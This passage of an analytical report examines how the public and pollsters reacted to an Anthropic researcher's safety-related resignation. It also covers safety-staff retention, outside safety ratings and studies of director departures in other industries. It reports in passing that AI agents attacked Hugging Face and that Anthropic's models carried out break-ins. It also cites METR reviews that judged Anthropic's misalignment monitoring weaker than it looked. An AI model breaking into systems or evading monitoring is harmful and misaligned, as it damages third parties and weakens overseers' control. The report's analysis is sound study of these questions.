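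Heavy coverage can also fail to reach most of the public. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models had been a major story in the technology press. Yet in February 2026, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

### Availability cascades

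In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade, in which a warning can gain support mainly through repetition. People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A claim that keeps appearing in the news comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so more people repeat it, which produces more news.

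They thought two pressures kept such cascades going. People who know little about a subject reasonably take other people's concern as information. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built over buried chemical waste, where they argued that public fear was much greater than the evidence of harm justified.

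Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him over Sharma or Geoffrey Hinton. Going viral is evidence for a warning only if true warnings go viral more often than false ones. If both have a one in 50 chance of going viral, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the view count is no evidence either way. Leike had co-led a safety team at the company he was criticising, but he reached a small fraction as many people as a pretraining researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months.

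Many people were also ready to think badly of the industry by September. According to trackers Lichtenberg cites, opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By the time Coxon resigned, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People who are already angry about their power bills may be quicker to share a post that accuses the same companies of recklessness.

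There was some reason for the post to spread, though. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who was staying at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, while Leike and Sharma had no comparable support in their first hours. But his agreement is an equally good reason to believe the warning however many people read it.

### The polls of September 2026

Four polls came out in the weeks after the resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. The others are in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (a Reuters report), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

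| Poll | Dates | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, ±2.2 points | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. 48% favour a pause in development and 31% favour carrying on |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults, ±2.5 points | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. Slowing development is more popular than stopping it |
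| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 US adults, ±3 points | 73% worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm. 55% say a slowdown would be good and 13% say bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | National sample of adults | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |

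The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac got 73% by asking whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and a person might say yes while thinking it very unlikely. Public First's 63% includes 26% who chose "moderate", a word that could mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another. Without them, the figure is 37%.

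Other pollsters found much lower numbers before the resignation. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said that human extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans from late 2025, the most common fear was losing jobs, at 64%. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. These figures don't establish that fear rose from 27% to 73%.

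Some of the answers probably express a mood more than a forecast. In the Public First poll, 17% said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, whereas Hubinger, whose estimate alarmed many people, said only that the chance was above 10% within a decade. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes the poll as a sign of how deeply people dislike AI, but warns that majority opinion is not a good guide to whether the danger is real.

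The fear extends beyond the United States. Public First asked the same questions on the same dates in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Across the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

### Did opinion change?

Polls can show a change in opinion only when a pollster repeats a question in the same words. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable data on AI are rare, but two repeated questions have results from shortly after the resignation.

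Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since it first asked in March. Both polls have sampling error, so the change between them is less certain than either figure. If the August poll had a 3-point margin of error, like the latest one, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), which is larger than the 3-point rise. If opinion had not moved, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

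The poll was too small to show whether opinion changed. The true change could have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, and a 7-point rise in a month would be large.

By contrast, Quinnipiac reported little change when it repeated a question about AI's effect on people's daily lives. In September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The March poll also showed that opinion had already worsened on some subjects. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%.

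Several other series had been getting worse before Coxon resigned:

- Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. In 2023, the figure had been 40%.
- Anger about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).
- Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June, compared with 50% a year earlier. The latest figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the margin on the change is larger, so a rise of 2 points could be chance.

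The clearest long-term change is a political split. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be sampling error, but it took place over three years, so one resignation can't explain it.

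Other questions show a smaller split. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, stressed how close Trump and Harris voters were in the Public First poll, where 17% of each group thought humanity's destruction almost certain. They differed more on a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured. Trump called the danger a hoax while Public First was still collecting answers. If some of his voters followed his lead, their answers may have offset part of the resignation's effect on everyone else.

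YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on an Economist poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Its headline is more consistent with the alarm in Congress than the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac trends are. But even if concern rose quickly over the summer, part of the rise would be due to the attacks by AI agents.

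Opinion may have changed most in how much priority voters give AI, which these questions don't measure. Jain reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues in early summer, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two. Reading Coxon's post could not make people who already believed in the danger much more convinced, but it might lead them to vote on it. Asking the same voters again about their priorities would test this.

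### Separating the resignation from other news

None of these polls measured the effect of the resignation by itself. All of the September fieldwork with known dates took place after Amodei's essay, and after Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed a slowdown. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins the day after Coxon posted. On the day he resigned, OpenAI also announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Any of these events could have made people more worried about AI.

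The poll questions do not separate them either. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, but the question was about the companies' statements. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to warnings about rogue agents. No pollster in the table reported how many people had heard of Coxon, or compared their views with those of people who hadn't.

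Even that comparison would be unreliable, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to notice news about it. The other five countries in the Public First survey can't serve as a comparison group, since people there could read the post too.

The closest thing to a poll from before the resignation was published the day after it. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% were against. Because the results came out so soon, the firm probably collected most or all of the answers before Coxon posted, so broad support for strong measures seems to have existed already. The difference between this 68% and Public First's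 48% does not mean that support fell, because the two polls asked different questions. Data for Progress described a bill with a new regulator to set safety rules, whereas Public First offered a choice between a pause and the benefits of more advanced AI.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the resignation. A pollster would randomly assign people to four groups that differed only in what they read: an account of the resignation, an account of the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives' statements, or nothing. To have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference, the pollster would need roughly 4,000 people in each group. The total of 16,000 is about eight times as many as Public First questioned in the United States. The result would still understate the news's initial effect, because many people in every group would already have heard it.

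### Whom people believe

Few Americans trust AI companies. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's own survey, only 15% trusted them to make the right decisions about how to build and use AI. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) describes an August CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of people aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei, Altman and several other chief executives to expand AI responsibly. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and that few had confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

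A good part of the public seems to think that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say but should not be in charge. About half of the Public First sample thought these leaders truly believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's sample had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders.

Public First asked about leaders, who still profit from the technology. An employee who has given up shares to leave might seem more credible. In a classic psychology experiment that supports this idea, *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was more persuasive when he argued for tougher law enforcement than for weaker, because the tougher policy was against his own interest. Likewise, Coxon's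 lost shares should have helped him persuade people, provided they knew about the loss. Many people who saw only his first post would not have known.

The polling firm Engagious came close to testing whom people believe about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen. In July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

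In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both sides. Even in July, participants supported specific rules, such as government testing and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

The result suggests that people find an event more convincing than an authority, but the test was not a controlled experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For instance, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious did not report the number of participants or name a sponsor, and it was looking for a message that would build support for regulation. Focus groups are usually small, so the results can't show what share of Americans would react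 the same way.

If the finding holds up, it is awkward for departing employees. A warning like Coxon's is closer to the July script because it relies on people accepting an insider's judgement about the future. Daniel Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI's exit contract was closer to the August script because he described something that had happened.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared message topics rather than speakers. In their test of 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because nothing in ordinary life is comparable to an AI takeover. The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They were looking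 for ways to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to want the right answer but also a strategy to promote.

Coxon's post counts against reading this work as proof that people will ignore talk of extinction. It counts less against Trippenbach and colleagues' own argument, because they had already acknowledged that such warnings can briefly attract media attention without leading the public to act. Neither they nor Engagious tested a warning from a former employee. A researcher could do so cheaply by showing people the same warning from a chief executive, a current employee, someone who had left for a competitor and someone who had left with nothing.

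### Sincere warning, coordinated campaign or marketing

Commentators disagreed from the first day about how to interpret the resignation. Deutscher reports that hundreds of people in the industry responded, many with alarm and others with doubts.

Those who took it as a sincere warning could point to the shares Coxon gave up and the senior colleagues who agreed with him. Axios adds that people at the leading companies work with models weeks before the public does and see early data on future models months ahead, so they may be frightened by progress that outsiders don't know about. A sincere insider's fear is therefore worth hearing, but outsiders can't check whether it is justified until the company releases the model, when the insider may already be worried about a newer one.

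Others suspected a coordinated campaign, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert raised the possibility. Two days after the resignation, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The best evidence for coordination is the timing. Sanders announced his bill five days before Coxon posted, a poll in favour of the bill appeared the day after the post, and three more safety researchers explained their own exits within a week.

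Most of this has a simpler explanation. Sanders and the pollsters were working to a political timetable that was already public. Joe Benton said that Coxon's post had led him to publish sooner than he had planned, which fits a reaction to the news better than a plan. Alex Turner, who also backed Coxon's account in public, had left Google DeepMind in June. Maxime Fournes, the head of the campaign group PauseAI, wrote the following Monday that this was "the kind of chance we have dreamed of", according to Understanding AI. Campaigners clearly made use of the resignation, but Fournes wrote as if the opportunity had only just come up. Messages between Coxon and the others from before 8 September would be much stronger evidence of a plan. Even if they existed, they would not show that anyone was lying, since people who share a fear often decide to speak up together.

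The marketing theory, that talk of dangerously powerful AI makes the product sound valuable, fits Coxon badly. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but he had no Anthropic shares to profit from and had just told investors and customers that the company was behaving irresponsibly. Axios observes that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster progress, critics hear "hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", which is a fair complaint about the companies. But Axios also reports that the AI companies were in "full panic" over how much the public disliked them, which is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt.

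The day after the resignation, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was honest about the risk of extinction, the risk should appear in its S-1. The risk did appear there seven weeks later, but companies going public tend to list any danger that might later matter.

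## Staff counts, retention rates and outside safety ratings

The departures that reach the news are a small and unusual sample. Data firms, nonprofits and one former employee have each provided some of the broader data, including staff numbers, retention rates and ratings of how well each company manages risk.

### Counting safety staff

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. By his count, about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. He had resigned in April, so he was counting partly from outside, though he still had friends doing this work at the company. Goldman names ten people who left, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and John Schulman.

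The count covered people who studied how to control future systems. It left out those who worked on the safety of ChatGPT and other current products, and including them could change the result a lot. For example, if there were 60 of them and none had left, OpenAI would have lost 14 of 90 safety staff, or 16%. Some members of the disbanded Superalignment team had moved to other teams, where OpenAI let them work on similar projects. Whether to count those moves as losses is debatable.

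Goldman added a reply from OpenAI the next day, in which a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. OpenAI neither disputed Kokotajlo's figures nor gave its own. It could easily have refuted a badly wrong estimate, so its silence on them is mild evidence that he was roughly right, but companies often decline to discuss staffing whatever the facts are.

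AI companies have disclosed little more since. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies about twice a year. In April, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it asked nine companies how many full-time technical employees they had in teams that mainly do safety research. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" people, who worked on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people worked in them.

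### Retention and hiring

Figures for whole companies are easier to find. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database that tracks more than 650 million professionals, checked how many of the people hired by leading AI companies between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Engineers were also eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is only two percentage points, though, which would be four people if Anthropic had hired 200 in that period.

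OpenAI's retention rate gives a rough benchmark for Kokotajlo's count. If people left at a steady pace, 67% retention over two years means about 18% left each year. At that rate, OpenAI would have lost about four of its 30 AGI safety staff between January and August 2024, but Kokotajlo counted 14. Ordinary turnover can't explain a difference that large, even if his count was off by several people. The count doesn't show that all 14 left because of safety concerns, though. Kokotajlo could only guess at other people's reasons, and Schulman said lack of support was not why he was leaving.

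Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

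These ratios of hires to departures depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. If two companies each start the year with 1,000 staff and lose 200, one that grows by 10% has to hire 300 people, a ratio of 1.5. One that doubles in size has to hire 1,200, a ratio of 6, although its staff are just as likely to leave. Zeki also estimated that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Combined with the hiring ratios, this suggests that for every 100 such staff at the start of a year, about 7 people leave Anthropic and 21 leave OpenAI. The calculation is crude because the growth rates are averages since 2022, but the results are close to SignalFire's, which work out at about 11% and 18% a year.

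The hiring ratios are less consistent. SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic was hiring only 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, according to Tech Today's *SignalFire*, a retelling of a Wall Street Journal story. The two firms define the jobs differently and may have covered different periods, but their ratios differ by a factor of eight, which is a good reason not to rely on either. Neither firm published a rate for xAI.

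### Why retention doesn't measure safety staffing

Safety staff are a small part of any of these companies. If a company of 5,000 people lost half of its 100-person safety team, its overall retention rate would fall by only one percentage point. Anyone who changes jobs within the company also counts as having stayed. When Aleksander Mądry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela moved from running OpenAI's preparedness work to other jobs there, the company's retention rate would not have changed. Zeki excludes managers and executives, so a departing head of safety might not appear in its data.

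People also leave for reasons that have little to do with frontier risk. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people had recently left because of large cash offers, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. None of these reasons implies that DeepMind was careless about safety, although a demoralised company might become careless.

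Money can also keep people at a company. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Some of its staff may have stayed mainly for the listing. If many of them leave once they can sell their shares, that wouldn't necessarily mean they had lost faith in the company's safety work.

### Outside ratings and reviews

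The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of the companies themselves. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and graded each company in the areas they knew best. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Anthropic scored highest of the nine companies, with 2.66, or a C+. On existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very advanced AI, no company scored above a D+.

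Three of the indicators are about whistleblowing. The institute scored each company's policy out of 10, giving Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 5.4 and 5.7, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. None of the nine companies got any points for checking whether employees suffer retaliation in the year after an investigation ends. A company can also have a good written policy and still treat its critics badly. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that exposes Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir, to a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks her non-disparagement agreement.

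Another of the three indicators, on each company's track record, takes account of "departures linked to safety governance". Anyone who uses the index to confirm what departures suggest is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice. The overlap probably has little effect on the overall score. If the experts had weighted all the indicators within each area equally, the track record would have made up about 4% of that score. The overlap matters more for the governance grade, where the track record is one of four indicators.

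The index has other weaknesses. It relies mostly on what companies publish, which makes it hard to tell a careless company from a secretive one. Companies can also earn credit for returning the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before that autumn's resignations.

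METR's reviews are narrower but use evidence that the public can't see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the report's public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

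The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk from AI-run research had been low in July. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

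Neither review contradicts the staff who warned of extinction. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September but said in the same post that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, criticized Anthropic in a statement the day before the company's shares began trading. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," the center wrote in the statement, which at least 80 technology researchers, executives and academics initially signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signers accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The center also objected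 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, Mint reports.

The statement is a judgement by people who know a lot about AI, economics or public policy, and it isn't based on any measurement of their own. Most of the reasons for it were already public. One signer, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor. The signers judged only Anthropic, so the statement doesn't show whether it is better or worse than other AI companies. Max Tegmark also signed, though four months earlier the institute he co-founded had ranked Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible if he thinks the whole industry is unsafe.

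### Five companies compared

The exits in this table are resignations between January 2024 and early December 2026 in which the person publicly criticised the company or warned about AI. Dismissals are excluded, and the counts are minimums because some exits got little coverage.

| Company | Known public exits | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Nolan) | Overall safety score (Future of Life Institute) |
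|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 safety staff, 2 other researchers | 80% | 22 (2025) | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 7 safety staff, 2 other researchers | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 safety staff | 78% | About 2 (mid-2026) | 2.01 |
| Meta | None known | 64% | 3 (2025) | 1.32 |
| xAI | None known | No figure | No figure | 0.65 |

Anthropic does better than OpenAI in every column. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi also thinks OpenAI's cultural problems are deeper, based partly on conversations with staff. But thezvi also cites David Robinson's resignation and the dismissal of three safety researchers as evidence, so this opinion is not an independent check on the exit counts.

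Meta and xAI have the lowest scores and no known public exits. Someone who judged companies by resignations alone would rank them highest. The most likely explanation for xAI is that it has few safety staff who could resign, since the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. At Meta, former employees may fear penalties like the one Wynn-Williams faces. Journalists may also pay less attention to a resignation from a company that has never claimed to put safety first.

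Retention fits the safety scores better. Among the four companies with both figures, the two rankings differ only in the order of OpenAI and DeepMind. But if retention had nothing to do with safety, two rankings of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six. With five companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Even with all nine companies in the index, it would have to reach about 0.67.

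The companies also differ in age, size, pay and rate of growth, any of which could affect both retention and safety. SignalFire warned that some movement to Anthropic was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up while DeepMind had a large team of long-serving staff. The dates differ too, since SignalFire followed people hired by early 2023 and the safety scores describe the companies in 2026.

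### What a proper test would need

A proper test of why safety staff leave would start from a list of all safety staff at each company on a given date, including those who never speak in public. An independent body would have to hold the list, because companies treat such information as confidential. The test should also track engineers at the same company who do other work and have been there equally long. If both groups leave at the same rate, the cause is probably something like pay or morale. If safety staff leave faster, disagreement over safety is a more plausible explanation.

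Researchers would record the date of every departure and interview each person in confidence, once when they left and again some months later, when a new job or a share sale might have made it easier to speak. Companies would have to waive any agreement that stopped people from answering. Two researchers who did not know how the company had since behaved would then sort the reasons for leaving into categories such as safety disputes, pay, exhaustion and dismissal.

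Researchers need to choose the outcomes in advance, or they could search the record for whichever failures fit the departures. Missed commitments are an obvious choice, but many commitments are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

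Researchers would therefore have to turn each commitment into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company published a safety report by the day it released a model. They would also have to decide on exceptions beforehand, such as whether a model like GPT-4.1, which OpenAI said was not a frontier model, needs a report.

Serious incidents are harder to use because companies that monitor their models closely find more of them, and a well-publicised resignation may prompt a search that turns up old incidents. Some incidents also take months to surface, as the January break-in by one of Anthropic's models did. The same assessors should search every company's records equally thoroughly, without knowing who has left. They should date each incident by when it happened and count only the exits that came before it, since incidents can also cause resignations.

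Serious incidents are also rare, which would make the test slow. In an invented example, a company has a serious incident in 10% of ordinary quarters and in 20% of quarters that follow an unusual number of safety staff departures. Researchers would need about 200 quarters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Collecting that much data from five companies would take 20 years, even if departures were high half the time. If the test instead used late safety reports, and these rose from 30% of quarters to 60%, about 40 quarters of each kind would be enough, and researchers could collect those from the same companies in four years.

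## What studies of other industries found

A good test of safety departures as a signal at five AI companies could take two decades. Researchers who study ordinary listed companies can compare thousands of firms and have public records of what went wrong at each. Their results show how strong similar signals are where researchers have tested them, but can't settle what a resignation from an AI company means.

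### Directors who leave unexpectedly

The closest match is a study of independent directors, who are board members with no other ties to the company. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed 16,497 of them at 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010. The directors left 7,154 board seats in that time, mostly for routine reasons. For example, turning 70 roughly tripled a director's chance of leaving in a given year.

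They built a statistical model to find the departures that were harder to explain. It estimated how likely each director was to stay another year, using factors such as age, other jobs, meeting attendance and the company's recent performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75% chance of staying, and about 30% of departures qualified. They then checked what happened to the company over the next 12 months.

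| Event in the next 12 months | Average rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects its published accounts because of an irregularity | 1.57% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholders file a class action alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| The shares have an extremely bad month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

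Profits also fell after surprise departures, and the companies' shares returned about 0.4 percentage points a month less than those of companies that had lost no independent directors. Expected departures had no such pattern. When Fahlenbrach and his co-authors counted expected and surprise departures together, they no longer found a link with bad events.

Even surprise departures are a weak signal. A rise from 18.8% to about 22% is a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2. If a safety researcher's exit were equally informative, an observer who put the chance that a company neglected safety at 30% should raise that estimate only to 34%.

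Bad events might follow a departure because the board has lost a valuable member, or because the director expected trouble and left. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at 124 directors who had died in office. A death also removes a member from the board, but it doesn't depend on what the director knew about the company's future. They found no clear increase in bad events after deaths and no fall in profits, so they concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble.

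That conclusion is less certain than the basic pattern. With only 124 deaths, the estimates were imprecise and could have missed a moderate effect. A separate analysis of extreme falls in the share price found some evidence that losing a director did cause harm.

In a sample of 361 announcements of surprise departures that did not coincide with other company news, the share price typically fell by 0.4–0.7% around the announcement. But the shares of companies with surprise departures continued to do badly for a year, which suggests that investors initially paid too little attention to the departures.

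### Directors who explain why they left

Among those 361 announcements, only two of the surprise departures came with a complaint about management. Most directors gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also cite research by Keren Bar-Hava and others, which found that directors generally don't tell the truth about why they resign. A polite farewell like Ilya Sutskever's is therefore not evidence that nothing is wrong.

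Some directors do resign in open conflict. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen studied 181 directors who resigned amid disputes at 80 small companies, an average of more than two per company, so many probably left over the same dispute. Cassandra Marshall collected 278 resignations after boardroom disputes. Michaël Dewally and Sarah Peck studied 52 directors who announced their resignations publicly, and found that younger directors with active careers were more likely to do so at companies performing poorly.

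Dewally and Peck's result could mean that younger directors are more willing to speak out, or that they have more to lose if future employers associate them with a failing company. Either way, investors could already see that performance was poor, so they may have learned little from the resignation.

A sample of only disputes also can't show whether leaving with a complaint predicts trouble better than leaving quietly. The strongest evidence on directors is therefore about people who mostly left without complaint, whereas observers of AI companies rely mainly on departing staff who criticized their employer.

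### Staff turnover

Most AI safety staff have more in common with ordinary employees than with directors. *Employee Turnover and Firm Performance* (Li, Lourie and colleagues, 2022) found that when more employees left a company, its return on assets and sales growth tended to be lower in the next quarter. Its future results were also less predictable. The link with poor performance disappeared when turnover was very low, which suggests that a company can benefit from losing some people. An AI company that loses 3% of its staff a year is not necessarily healthier than one that loses 6%.

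The link is also weak, according to *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, an earlier review of 48 samples by Julie Hancock and four colleagues. The finance magazine CFO reports that the correlation between turnover and profits was −0.03, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. For quality and safety it was −0.12, which means that turnover accounts for only about 1.4% of the differences between organisations on those measures.

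Employees control quality and safety more directly than profits, which may be why turnover correlates more strongly with quality and safety. If so, turnover in the teams that test a model should matter more to its safety than turnover across the company.

### Chief risk officers at banks

Banks are a useful comparison for safety appointments. In the early 2000s, after a series of scandals and new laws, many American banks promoted a risk expert to top management as chief risk officer. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, examined what happened to the banks' use of derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan.

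Pernell and colleagues studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps. They were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer, so it is less likely that these banks just traded more derivatives of every kind.

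JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and its holdings of credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between then and 2008. The whole market was booming in those years, so the comparison between banks is better evidence than this example.

Pernell and her co-authors suggest that an appointment meant to reduce risk could increase it, partly because risk managers had changed their aims. During the 1990s boom, banks saw little need for people whose job was to prevent losses, so risk managers began to present themselves as experts in earning the most profit for a given amount of risk. Newswise quotes Pernell as saying they came to think a margin for error "didn't serve shareholders". Once promoted, they encouraged banks to use the new derivatives to get closer to the permitted limits.

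The other reason is what Dobbin and his colleagues call organisational licensing. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good. At a bank, appointing a chief risk officer may have led trading managers to feel that someone else was handling risk, so they checked their own behaviour less carefully.

Both explanations are plausible, but a bank already planning to trade more derivatives might have hired a chief risk officer to manage them. Pernell also noted that many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis but got into much less trouble. She wondered whether Canada's risk officers had different aims or whether chief executives and investors there kept better control of them.

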